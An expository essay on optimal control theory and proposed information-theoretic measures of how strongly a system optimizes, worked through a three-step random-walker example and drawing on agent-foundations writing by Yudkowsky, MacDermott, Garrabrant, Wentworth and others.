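# Optimal control theory as a way to define and measure optimizing agents

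## What an optimal control problem is, and what a measure of optimization should tell us

Optimal control theory is the mathematics of steering a system over time at the least total cost. People use it to move robot arms, schedule work and manage financial portfolios. They specify how the system changes, which actions are available and the cost of each state and action, and the theory gives them a method for finding the best action in every situation.

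Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want of them, often face this problem in reverse. They start with a system that is already acting and want to know whether it is optimizing, for what, and how strongly. According to *Defining optimization*, an overview from the field of agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), people feel they know an optimizing system when they see one, but they have no accepted formal definition. The overview says a definition is needed because the danger of powerful AI systems lies in their ability to optimize their surroundings strongly.

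A thermostat, a chess program and a ball rolling downhill all end up somewhere predictable, but accounts differ on which of them count as agents or optimizers. Russell and Norvig's textbook classification, summarized in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), allows a thermostat to count as the most basic kind of agent, one that acts on fixed condition-action rules. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) doesn't count either the thermostat or the chess computer as an agent, because we can explain both perfectly well without supposing that they make choices. Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) counts the ball and valley together as a weak optimizing system, because the ball reaches the valley floor from a wide range of starting points, even if someone pushes it on the way. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system a stronger optimizer,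 because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it.

These authors disagree partly because they are measuring different things under one word. Control theory has exact terms for several of those things.

### The parts of a control problem

A system's state is everything about it at one moment that affects how it will change next. *Optimal Control Theory* (Todorov, 2006) uses air travel as an example. The state x is the city you are in, the action u is the flight you take, the cost is the ticket price, and the task is to reach your destination as cheaply as possible. In this example, each flight leads to a known city, but in most systems the result of an action is uncertain, so the dynamics give the probability p(x′|x,u) that the next state is x′ when the current state is x and the action is u.

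A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives an action for each state. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, argued for seeking policies instead of complete plans, because someone who knows what to do in whatever state they are in does not need to know the later decisions in advance. Bellman added that when outcomes depend on chance, comparing every complete plan is hopeless in practice, and one has to judge a policy by its average result.

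A running cost ℓ(x,u) is added at every step, and a final cost h(x) is added once, at the end. The horizon is the number of steps. If it is infinite, the total cost may be infinite too, so the objective has to be adjusted, for example by discounting later costs or by using the average cost per step.

The choice of cost affects how a controller reaches its goal. In *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, Tedrake (2024) considers a controller that must bring a brick on a frictionless surface to rest at a given point, using a push of limited strength. If the cost is time, the best policy is to push as hard as possible and then brake as hard as possible, and the brick arrives after a finite time. If the cost is the squared distance and speed, added up over time, the brick approaches the point exponentially. The destination is the same in both cases, so it does not reveal the cost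 function on its own. Both problems need a limit on the push or a penalty for effort, because otherwise the best policy would be an infinite force. Tedrake also remarks that reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward, is the machine-learning name for optimal control.

A much smaller system can show how the definitions work. A walker starts at 0 on a line and takes three steps, each of +1 or −1. If nobody steers, a fair coin decides each step, and the walker ends at −3, −1, +1 or +3 with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. This unsteered motion is the walker's default dynamics. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) calls it the free or uncontrolled dynamics, and allows almost any random process that gives no probability to physically impossible moves. We can stipulate a fair coin for the walker, but for a thermostat it is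 less obvious whether the default is a heater that stays off or one that switches on at random.

The central quantity of the theory is the cost-to-go: the least expected cost still to be paid from a given state onward. With n steps in all, and E standing for the average over chance, the cost-to-go from state x at time t is

V(x,t) = min E[ ℓ(xₜ,uₜ) + … + ℓ(xₙ₋₁,uₙ₋₁) + h(xₙ) | xₜ = x ],

where the minimum runs over all policies. Reverse the sign and you have what reinforcement learning researchers call the value function. The Bellman equation computes it backwards from the end, one step at a time.

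Suppose the walker chooses its steps, and the final cost is its distance from +3. The cost-to-go at the start is 0, because three steps up reach +3. After one step down, the walker is at −1 with two steps left. The closest it can get to +3 is +1, so the cost-to-go is 2. The cost-to-go depends on the number of steps left as well as the position. For example, at +1 it is 0 with two steps left and 2 with none left.

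We can now add a running cost c for every step that the walker chooses instead of leaving to the coin. If the coin decides every step, the walker ends at 0 on average, for an expected cost of 3. Each chosen step up lowers the expected final cost by 1 and adds c to the running cost. When c is 0.5, the best policy is to choose all three steps, and the cost-to-go at the start is 1.5. When c is 2, the best policy is to choose none of them, so an observer would see an optimal walker moving at random.

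Optimal control theory came out of the early Cold War. Pesch and Plail (2012), in *The Cold War and the Maximum Principle of Optimal Control*, trace it to the question of how a fighter aircraft can get from cruising flight to a good position against an attacker in the least time. Mathematicians at RAND, a think tank for the US armed forces, took up the question around 1950. Richard Bellman, also at RAND, was working on multistage decisions, a topic a colleague had suggested in the summer of 1949, according to the autobiography excerpts that Dreyfus selected. Bellman's method, dynamic programming, finds the cost-to-go for every state. In Moscow, Lev Pontryagin's group met members of the Soviet air force in 1955 to discuss the same interception problems, and a year later published the maximum principle, a set of conditions on a single best path. As Todorov explains, the maximum principle avoids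 the explosion in the number of states that makes dynamic programming require so much computation, but it applies only where chance plays no part. Bellman later regretted having been slow to see that dynamic programming applied to control. By 1959, Bellman and Kalaba were treating feedback control as a multistage decision process in *Dynamic Programming and Feedback Control*.

### Acting with and without looking

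Suppose a gust of wind decides the walker's first step at random, the walker chooses the other two, and the aim is to finish at +1. In open-loop control the walker acts without looking at the state, so it must choose both steps before it starts. Two steps up lead to +3 or +1 depending on the gust, and one up and one down lead to +1 or −1, so no fixed plan succeeds more than half the time.

In closed-loop control, the walker acts on information about the state. If the gust carried it to +1, it takes one step up and one down; if the gust carried it to −1, it takes two steps up. It now succeeds every time, with the same actions available as before.

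Todorov, in *Optimality principles in sensorimotor control* (2004), reports that open-loop models often accurately predict human movement averaged over many repetitions of a task. But in these models, the brain areas that handle control during the movement have very little to do.

In the intermediate case, partial observation, the controller sees only something related to the state. In general, the best policy then keeps a running estimate of how probable each state is and acts on that. If the walker has a sensor that reports the gust's direction correctly three times out of four, and no other view of its position, it succeeds three times out of four. Delay has a similar effect to noise. Muscles respond slowly and nerve signals have a long way to travel, so the nervous system needs some means of prediction to compensate, as Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied sensorimotor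 control*.

### Counting in bits

Proposals for measuring optimization borrow heavily from information theory, and mostly from three of its quantities.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. Four equally likely endpoints would have an entropy of 2 bits. The unsteered walker's four endpoints are not equally likely, so their entropy is lower, at 1.81 bits. If a walker always reaches +3, the entropy of its endpoint is 0.

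The mutual information between X and Y is the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces our uncertainty about the other. It equals I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know Y. If the unsteered walker's first step is up, it will end at −1, +1 or +3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. The entropy is the same if the first step is down. Knowing the first step therefore reduces the entropy of the endpoint from 1.81 bits to 1.5, so the mutual information between them is 0.31 bits.

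The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)] measures how far a distribution p departs from another distribution q. If a step goes up with probability 3/4 instead of the default 1/2, its divergence from the default step is 0.19 bits, while the default's divergence from it is 0.21 bits. The difference between the two orders can be much larger. A walker that always ends at +3 diverges from the default by 3 bits, but the default's divergence from that walker is infinite, because the default gives some probability to endpoints the walker never reaches.

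### Preferences and utilities

A walker that always ends at −3 also diverges from the default by 3 bits. To call one of these walkers a success and the other a failure, we need a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better. A ranking is enough to tell whether a system is moving toward better or worse outcomes. *Order-theoretic optimization* notes that comparing how strongly two systems are optimizing typically requires more structure, such as a probability measure or a utility function.

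A ranking of endpoints is also not enough to settle choices that involve risk. Suppose the walker prefers higher endpoints and must choose between a certain +1 and an even chance of −1 or +3. If the four endpoints, from lowest to highest, have utilities 0, 1, 9 and 10, the certain +1 is worth 9 and the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. If the utilities are 0, 1, 2 and 10, the ranking is the same, but the gamble is better, at 5.5 against 2. This probability-weighted average is called expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. A controller that minimizes expected cost does the same thing, with cost as negative utility.

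*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) points out that multiplying all the utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change any choices, so only ratios of differences in utility are meaningful. A measure of optimization that doubles when the utilities are doubled therefore partly reflects the arbitrary scale on which they were written.

### Four things "how much does it optimize?" can mean

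A reader of *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a sequel to that work, raised a difficult case. Someone who wants money can either take a menial job or rob a stranger at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays better, but the robbery is surely harder to pull off, so why should it count as less optimization? The discussion that followed distinguished how difficult a result is, how desirable it is, and how wide a range of options the person had. A fourth question is whether the person is pursuing a goal at all.

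In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) measures how unlikely a result was by taking the default probability of doing at least as well and converting it to bits. For a walker that prefers higher endpoints and reaches +3, that probability is 1/8, or 3 bits. The figure depends on the default and does not describe how the walker got there.

A measure of optimization should tell us how close an agent came to the best possible performance. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a bounded agent partly by a failure rate, which limits how far the agent's chance of achieving a goal may fall below that of an optimal agent. To use this measure, we have to decide which of the agent's limits the optimal agent shares. For example, the walker with the unreliable sensor reaches its target three times out of four. Its failure rate is 1/4 compared with an ideal walker that sees the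 gust clearly, but 0 compared with an ideal walker that has the same poor sensor.

We can also measure how much the agent could have brought about, which depends on the range of possible results rather than the actual one. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) does this with two entropies. The entropy of the next state should be high, so that the agent can reach many states, and the entropy of the next state given the action should be low, so that control is reliable. The first entropy minus the second is the mutual information between action and next state. A walker free to choose all three steps can pick any of four endpoints, so its choices can carry up to 2 bits of information about where it ends.

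These questions can have different answers even in a simple case. Imagine three walkers that all finish at +3. The first flipped coins and was lucky, the second was on a ratchet that turned every step into a step up, and the third chose its steps. All three reached the best possible endpoint, and all score 3 bits for improbability against the fair-coin default. But the third walker's actions could have carried 2 bits of information about the endpoint, while the other two score 0 on this measure because they had no choices to make.

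Yudkowsky uses message length to test how well a goal explains a system's behaviour. Stating the goal and how good the system is at achieving it should shorten the whole description of what the system then does. For the walker that sees the gust clearly and always finishes at +1, naming the target takes 2 bits, because it is one of four endpoints. By default +1 has probability 3/8, so each run that ends there takes 1.4 bits to report without the goal and none with it. After two runs, stating the goal makes the total description shorter. A goal has no such advantage for the ratchet, since "every step goes up" is just as short as any goal and predicts just as well. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a coin that always lands heads.

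A looser test, which requires only that the behaviour be optimal for some goal, counts far too many systems as optimizers. Suppose the walker's goal is to reach +10 in three steps. Every policy fails equally, so every policy is optimal, including wandering at random. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes a similar objection, with unreachable cheese as the goal. Giving a system no credit for goals it cannot affect handles the most obvious cases but, according to that paper, not all of them.

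Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that telling meaningful goals from trivial ones requires a reference point, and that the choice of reference point is arbitrary. Without one, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be read as wanting 20 degrees, and a rock as wanting to roll down the hill. Message length seems a better reference point than most because it rules out the rock's goal, since "it wants to roll downhill" predicts nothing that "it rolls downhill" does not. But whether something counts as having a goal still depends on what the observer could have predicted without assuming one. Yudkowsky accepts that a powerful enough mind might be able to predict a human being without attributing goals to them, and the same mind would hardly need to attribute goals to a chess program.

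## Optimization power measured in bits

As a formula, Yudkowsky's measure gives an outcome x an optimization power of

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the default probability. Each extra bit halves the chance of doing as well by default. An optimizer that exerts 20 bits can therefore hit a target that is one in a million, as Yudkowsky put it in *Optimization* (2008), the post that first set out the measure. If the walker prefers to end as far to the right as possible, its four endpoints score as follows.

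| Endpoint | Default probability | Default probability of doing at least as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3 |
| +1 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1 |
| −1 | 3/8 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| −3 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel score an action with an uncertain result by averaging the scores of its possible outcomes. Under this rule the unsteered walker scores 0.82 bits, because lucky outcomes raise the average and no outcome scores below zero.

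Yudkowsky's posts also allow counting outcomes instead of giving them probabilities. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that this leaves it unclear what a "random try" is. If we count the walker's four endpoints equally, reaching +3 is worth 2 bits, but if we count its eight possible paths equally, it is worth 3. A comment on MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's post gives a more extreme example. If we add a vast number of outcomes in which the laws of physics break, and rank them all below the normal ones, anything that obeys physics counts as a very powerful optimizer. A default probability distribution avoids this by giving the impossible outcomes zero probability.

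In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky interprets the score as how surprising the outcome would be if you believed no optimizer was present, so a high score is strong evidence that there is one. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't always follow. If a steering walker always reaches +3, a walker that ends at +1 can't have been steering, even though its endpoint scores 1 bit. To judge the evidence, we also need to know how likely the outcome is when an optimizer is present.

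The score does not measure effort. Another commenter imagined two buttons, one of which produces the best possible world and the other a taco. They are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly higher. Yudkowsky treats effort separately, and suggests in *Optimization* that intelligence is optimization power divided by the resources used. Evolution is stupid by this standard, since human engineers need far less time and material. A reader of that post noted that without dividing by something like resources, the "best" algorithm is usually to try every possibility.

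Yudkowsky also sketches a version that scores a plan by the fraction of all possible plans with at least as high an expected utility, which requires knowing the utility function and the probabilities. The walker that aims for +1 after a gust of wind has sixteen plans for responding with its two remaining steps. Two of them always succeed, so each scores 3 bits. The best plan that ignores the gust succeeds half the time. Ten of the sixteen plans do at least that well, so it scores 0.68 bits. The difference measures the value of observing the gust, which a score for a single endpoint can't show.

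### The world without the agent

The default distribution has to describe what would happen if the agent weren't there. MacDermott's example is a robot that tidies rooms. If its owner thinks the room had a 1/2048 chance of becoming tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits for a tidy room. If the owner thinks there was a 1/4 chance that a flatmate would have tidied it, the same robot scores 2 bits. The walker's score is just as sensitive to the default distribution. If its default coin lands up three times out of four, reaching +3 is worth 1.25 bits instead of 3.

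Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, argues in *Meaning and Agency* (2023) that building this distribution already requires finding the agent. In an example from Yudkowsky, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. To measure the friend's optimization power, we compare the result with where a car would end up if it turned at random at each junction. You believe the driver is competent, so to construct this baseline you have to forget that competence while keeping everything else you know. Demski suspects that an algorithm for doing this would need an "agency detector", because it has to identify the agent before it can remove it. If so, the measure can only test a candidate that somebody has already identified.

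Alex Altair, another agent foundations researcher, replied that the deletion isn't so strange. To judge how competent a friend is, you can imagine what a typical person would do in their place. Sometimes there is nothing to delete, as when someone climbs a hill expecting forest and finds a grid of suburban houses. Their actual expectation had no optimizer in it. Altair regards the measure as a direct application of Bayes' theorem, which makes it relative to a prior by design, and thinks optimization is only meaningful relative to some other expectation. Demski agreed that people can do this kind of deletion, but doubted that a satisfying mathematical version exists that doesn't rely on some other way of detecting agents.

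Altair's reply explains what the number means, but it doesn't help us find the optimizers in an unlabelled system. This difficulty is easy to miss in the walker example because we already know which steps are the walker's and can replace them with coin flips. It is just as easy to miss in any control problem, because the dynamics p(x′|x,u) already separate the controller's actions u from the state x.

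A further worry, which Garrett Baker raised in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, is that the more you know about how an agent works, the less its success surprises you, so an optimization algorithm would count as less of an optimizer if you wrote it yourself. The reply there was that the default depends only on how likely you think the room was to become tidy without the robot, so knowing how the robot works doesn't change it. Being more certain that the room would have stayed messy raises the score. Anyone who distrusts imagined worlds could run an experiment, setting up the same messy room with and without the robot. But if the room never becomes tidy without the robot, the estimated default probability is 0 and the score is infinite, so somebody still has to decide how improbable a tidy room is.

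Demski's own proposal uses the observer's honest beliefs as the baseline. Alice regards Bob as optimizing a utility function if, with that function as her own, she would copy his choice after learning it. An observer who can't see the gust, but knows that the walker can, would copy the walker's steps, so the walker counts as an agent. The test gives a yes or no instead of a number of bits. Demski suggested ranking one agent above another if Alice would still follow the first's choice after hearing the second's, but a reader found a case in which this ranking isn't transitive. Alice would also fail to recognize a weaker chess player as an agent, unless she judges from the standpoint of someone who knows less or has less time to think. Flint's definition, under which an optimizing system reaches a target from many starting points, also avoids deleting the agent.

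### Six requirements and what they leave

Even with an agreed default, a ranking doesn't record how much better one outcome is than another. In the sequel to their first post, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that does. They write it as OP(p, pₐ, u), where p is the default distribution, pₐ is the distribution that action a produces, and u is the utility function. It should meet six formal requirements:

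1. It changes continuously with p, pₐ and u.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves it unchanged.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities leaves it unchanged.
4. It is zero when the action leaves expected utility where it was.
5. An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. If a coin chooses between two actions, the score is the average of their two scores, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

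The sixth requirement holds exactly when an action's score is the average of the scores for single outcomes, just as entropy is the average information in single events. An informal seventh requirement is that the measure should be interesting and not weird. In particular, it shouldn't just restate expected utility.

Yudkowsky's measure fails the first, fourth and fifth requirements. It fails the fourth because it gives the unsteered walker 0.82 bits even though the walker's expected utility hasn't changed. The paper's example for the fifth has three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4, each with default probability 1/3. One action produces the middle outcome for certain. The default does at least that well with probability 2/3, so the action scores 0.58 bits. The other action is an even gamble between the worst outcome, which scores 0 bits, and the best, which scores 1.58, for an average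 of 0.79 bits. The gamble scores higher even though its expected utility is 2, compared with 3 for the certain outcome.

The same example shows that the measure is not continuous. As the utility of the worst outcome rises from 0 toward 3, the middle outcome keeps its score of 0.58 bits until the two utilities are equal. Then every outcome is at least as good as the middle one, so its score drops to 0.

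Altair doesn't count any of this against the measure. In Altair's view, optimization is only movement up an ordering, and utility functions belong to agents, which need them to choose between gambles. This defends scoring a single outcome, but it doesn't justify averaging the scores over a gamble. Averaging assumes how much a good result makes up for a bad one, and the counterexample shows that this assumption can conflict with the agent's own preferences.

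Many measures satisfy the first six requirements, and each one is the expected value, under pₐ, of some rescaled version of the utility function (Proposition 1 of the sequel).

By the sixth requirement, the score of an action is an average of scores f(x) for single outcomes. By the second and third, f depends only on the preferences that u represents, and not on the scale used to write them down. By the fifth, f ranks every gamble exactly as u does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem says that two utility functions which agree on all gambles can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant, so f must be u rescaled. Finally, the fourth requirement fixes the constant, because the default has to score 0. What remains is

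OP(p, pₐ, u) = k · (Eₐ[u] − E₀[u]),

where Eₐ and E₀ are averages under the action and the default. The positive factor k may depend on the default and the utility function, but not on what the agent did.

Only the choice of unit remains free. A commenter on the first post had suggested a natural one, the standard deviation of utility under the default. If the walker's utility is its final position, this standard deviation is √3, or about 1.73. Always reaching +3 then scores 1.73, always reaching +1 scores 0.58, and wandering scores 0. These scores are sensible, but they are only improvements in expected utility expressed in another unit. The authors leave open whether a cleverer choice of k could produce something interesting, and take the result as moderately strong evidence that no measure meets all seven requirements.

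Two earlier attempts to bring in utilities had trouble with the zero point. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried replacing the share of default probability with a share of default utility, counted upward from the worst outcome. In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, the middle outcome then scores 0 bits. Adding a disaster with utility −100 raises that score to 0.57 bits, even though the disaster has no chance of happening. They rejected the idea because of this sensitivity, though they expected such a disaster to lower scores and in this example it raises one.

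Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) proposes taking the rate at which a changing distribution's expected utility rises and dividing it by the current size of that expected utility. Changing the unit of utility doesn't affect the score, but adding a constant does. The unsteered walker's expected position is 0, so computing the score would mean dividing by zero. If we add 10 to every utility, steering to +3 raises expected utility from 10 to 13, a relative gain of 0.3. If we add 100 instead, the relative gain is 0.03, although the preferences and behaviour are the same. A later post, *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014), called the attempt promising but inconclusive.

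### Credit for the least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, whose proposal MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel present in the sequel, gives up the sixth requirement in order to keep the other five. The idea is to start from a measure of disturbance that takes no account of goals, and to credit an action with the least disturbance that could have achieved an equally good result. With KL divergence as the disturbance, the score for an improvement is

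min D(p‖p′), over all distributions p′ with expected utility at least Eₐ[u].

An agent that changes a great deal without raising expected utility much gets a small score, because a smaller change would have done as well. If the action lowers expected utility, the score is negative, and its magnitude is the smallest divergence of pₐ from any distribution at least as good as the default.

A walker that always ends at +1, again with position as its utility, scores 1 bit on Yudkowsky's measure but only 0.23 on Garrabrant's. Slightly tilting the probabilities toward the right would also produce an average position of +1, so most of the walker's precision is unnecessary to reach that average. If the walker instead tosses a coin to decide whether to go to +1 or wander, its average position is +0.5 and Garrabrant's measure gives it 0.06 bits, about half the average of the scores for the two behaviors.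 This violates the sixth requirement, so the measure can't score single outcomes. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare this to having a notion of entropy without a notion of information, but they don't consider it fatal for anyone who doesn't care about the analogy.

The order of the two distributions matters here as well. Always reaching +3 gives a higher average than any other distribution, and the default's divergence from it is infinite. A walker that always reaches +3 therefore scores infinitely many bits, even though its world has only four endpoints, and so does the robot that always tidies the room. If we swap the order and minimize D(p′‖p), the walker scores 3 bits and the robot 11, which are Yudkowsky's figures. The always-+1 walker then scores 0.25 bits, close to its earlier score.

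### Utility as description length

Another way to get from utilities to bits is to treat a utility function as a code. A code uses fewer bits on average if it gives shorter codewords to more common outcomes. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for "e". If a model q assigns probability q(x) to an outcome x, the ideal codeword for x is −log₂ q(x) bits long. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) used this to restate what an expected-utility maximizer does.

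Given a utility function u, define a model in which better outcomes are more probable:

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The codeword for x then has length log₂ Z − u(x). Since Z doesn't depend on what the agent does, an action that raises expected utility by one unit shortens the expected description by exactly one bit. Maximizing expected utility and minimizing the expected length of the description are the same task.

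For the walker with position as its utility, log₂ Z is 3.41. The codeword for +3 takes 0.41 bits, the one for +1 takes 2.41, the one for −1 takes 4.41, and the one for −3 takes 6.41. Lengths needn't be whole numbers, because a code can pack many outcomes together. Encoding the unsteered walker's final position takes 3.41 bits on average, so steering to +3 saves 3 bits.

This equals Yudkowsky's figure only by accident. If we double every utility, the walker makes the same choices, but the lengths now run from 0.09 to 12.09 bits, and steering to +3 saves 6 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's main objection is that the extra "bits" one action has over another are just extra units of utility under a new name, so they change with the scale. Wentworth's derivation also leaves the scale free, since it yields one model for every positive multiple of u.

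In the comments, Wentworth nevertheless defended the size of the savings. A reader had imagined someone who likes three quarters of all possible states, so that getting what they want narrows the possibilities by only 0.4 bits. Wentworth replied that the number should be small because such a person has a very large target, and that compression provides a meaningful sense in which changes are large or small. That is true of Yudkowsky's measure, which uses the fraction of states the person likes, but not of the code, because we can make the gap in code length between a liked and a disliked state as large as we want by choosing another multiple of u.

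The restatement does add something to the picture of what an optimizer does. The expected description length splits into two parts:

expected length = H(pₐ) + D(pₐ‖q).

Wentworth reads lowering the first part as making the world more predictable, and lowering the second as making it look like a particular model. But matching the model is the whole task only when the agent can't change the entropy. A walker whose endpoints matched q exactly would reach +3 only three times out of four and need 1.04 bits on average, while one that always reaches +3 needs 0.41. Wentworth suggests that the agent can't change the entropy in thermodynamics, and one can also fix the entropy by including extra random variables that the utility function ignores.

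A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suspected that real systems don't maximize utility exactly, but choose better options with higher probability, as q does. The scale of the utilities would then be meaningful, because it would show how large a difference in utility must be before the system optimizes for it. The preferences don't determine this scale, and a reply to the comment raised the question of where it comes from.

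### More than one step

All of these proposals compare one default distribution with one achieved distribution, as if the agent acted once. Shannon required of a measure of information, among other things, that the information in two independent events equal the sum of the information in each. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel think optimization should obey a similar rule. They call the sequential case the most interesting direction left to explore, but say they haven't worked out how to formulate it.

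The walker shows why this is hard. If we score each step separately, with up better than down, a step up is worth 1 bit and a step down 0. Three upward steps total 3 bits, the same as the score for ending at +3. Two upward steps and one downward step total 2 bits, but ending at +1 scores only 1. The endpoint score is lower because it counts every path that ends at +1 or higher, while the sum counts only the paths with upward steps at those same two moments.

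One possible requirement mentioned in the paper is that the score for going from a first distribution to a third should equal the score from the first to the second plus the score from the second to the third. Improvement in standard deviations does not meet this requirement. Steering all three steps at once scores 1.73. If the walker instead takes control one step at a time, each step raises the expected position by 1, but the remaining uncertainty shrinks, so the three scores are 0.58, 0.71 and 1, which add up to 2.28. Altair's rate of change does add up over time, as long as expected utility stays positive, because it is the rate of change of the logarithm of expected utility. The total still depends on the arbitrary zero point.

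*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that if states are only ranked, one can't average their ranks along a path. One can only take a quantile, such as the median, and must choose which one to use. However, Ortega and co-authors (2015) extend an information-theoretic account of single decisions to sequences, and KL control has a cost in bits that adds up from step to step.

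## Cost-to-go as a test of whether a system pursues a final outcome

Scoring a sequence of actions is hard if each step needs a separate score. The cost-to-go avoids this because it already accounts for everything that can still happen, so we can judge any step by how it changes the best result still available.

To compute the cost-to-go, start at the end. With no steps left there is nothing to decide, so V(x,n) = h(x), the final cost. With one step left, the controller pays for one action and then the final cost of wherever it lands, so the best action is the one with the lowest expected sum of the two. With two steps left the calculation is the same, except that V(x′,n−1) takes the place of the final cost. Once the controller has landed on x′, the cheapest way to continue doesn't depend on how it got there. Working backwards in this way gives the Bellman equation:

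V(x,t) = min over u of [ ℓ(x,u) + Σ p(x′|x,u) V(x′,t+1) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states x′. The argument depends on the state containing everything that matters for the future.

The alignment literature mostly uses payoffs instead of costs, so from here on V is a value and the minimum becomes a maximum. Suppose the walker's only payoff is its final position. With one step left, the values at −2, 0 and +2 are −1, 1 and 3. With two steps left, the values at −1 and +1 are 1 and 3, and the value at the start is 3.

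### A check that doesn't need to know the goal

Wentworth (2024), in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, asks what this recursion can tell us about a system whose goal we don't know. The example is a game in which a player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns. On each turn the player picks one of four operations:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone
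- add 2
- subtract 1
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

An operation that would take the number out of range does nothing. Only the final number earns points, and each possible final number can be worth any number of points.

There are about a million sequences of ten operations, so trying them all is slow. A program can instead store the value of every number at every turn, which takes only 4,000 look-ups. From 23 the operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the stored values have to satisfy

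V(23,5) = max { V(23,6), V(25,6), V(22,6), V(70,6) }.

If someone overwrites one of these entries, we can usually detect the error from these five numbers alone. Wentworth calls a table coherent if it passes every check of this kind. The points appear only in the entries for the end of the game, and the equations for earlier turns depend only on which moves the game allows. We could therefore check the values inside a trained program without knowing what it was trained to achieve. If the values fail a check, no assignment of points to final numbers would make them correct.

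Wentworth thinks people's values often fail in this way, because people pick up beliefs about what is worth pursuing from each other. For example, someone can come to place great value on spreading a message, even though doing so serves nothing else they want.

A system that chooses its actions from an incoherent table can still maximize utility over final outcomes, although Wentworth concludes that it can't. If we add 50 to every entry for turn 6 in a correct table, the table fails the checks on either side of that turn, but the options still rank in the same order, so the player makes the same moves and earns the maximum number of points. We can infer from a failed check that the numbers are wrong, but we have to look at the player's choices to find out whether the error matters.

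The check also works only because the intermediate turns earn nothing. Suppose we may invent a payoff for every step. If action u leads from x to x′, we can set its payoff to

r(x,u,t) = V(x,t) − V(x′,t+1).

If we set the payoff for each action to V(x,t) minus the next value, the two add up to V(x,t) whichever action is taken, so any table of values V satisfies the Bellman equation. We can also make any policy optimal by assigning a large enough payoff to whatever action it takes at each step, so any system, even a rock, can be described as a perfect maximizer.

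In a second post, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth compares this with electric fields. Any electric field can be produced by some arrangement of charges, but a field in empty space must obey equations that contain no charge terms. Likewise, the Bellman equation restricts behaviour only during the time before the outcomes the goal is about.

### From values to behaviour

Most systems don't have a table of values that we can inspect, but we can still ask whether any coherent table would explain what they do. Suppose that at time 1 a system always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, although it could keep what it has. No table can explain these swaps as choices of the higher-valued option, because at time 2 a carrot would have to be worth more than a cookie, a pizza more than a carrot, and a cookie more than a pizza.

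This assumes that none of the options are tied. Wentworth gives two ways of handling ties. If a system must randomize between tied options, a system that always makes the same choice has no ties, so the contradiction stands. If it must only avoid options with lower values, the cookie, carrot and pizza can all be worth the same. The system may then still have preferences, but not about which of these three foods it ends up with.

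*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* generalizes this to any system with a visible state, actions with certain results, and payoffs only at the end. It proves that some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally good, and identifies which ones. The proof has four steps:

1. If an optimal policy moves to A when it could have moved to B, then A is worth at least as much as B. If it makes the opposite choice from another state at the same time, A and B are worth the same.
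2. The value of A is the utility of the final state that the policy reaches from A, and the same holds for B. Those two final states are therefore equally good.
3. These equalities form chains. If the chains connect every final state, the policy can't be optimal for anything except complete indifference.
4. Otherwise, put the final states that must be equal into groups. The policy's choices between groups never form a cycle, so we can rank the groups, and the policy is optimal for that ranking.

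The simplest policy that fails the test is one that never moves, in a world where every state can be reached from every other. It stays wherever it starts although it could go anywhere else, so for this to be optimal, all states would have to be equally good.

How much the theorem rules out depends heavily on the environment. The walker has to choose in six situations: one at the start, two after the first step and three after the second. It therefore has 2⁶ = 64 policies that don't use chance. Some of these policies step up from 0 with one step left, but go down and back up from −1 with two steps left. The step from 0 shows that +1 is at least as good as −1. The detour shows that −1 is at least as good as +1, since the walker could have reached +1 instead, so the two endpoints must be equally good.

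But the theorem doesn't exclude any of the walker's 64 policies. Before the last step there are only three possible positions, so every policy misses at least one of the four endpoints and is optimal for avoiding it. If we require the walker to rank its endpoints strictly, 28 of the 64 policies remain. A system that passes the test may therefore have only a very weak goal, especially if the environment gives it few chances to act inconsistently.

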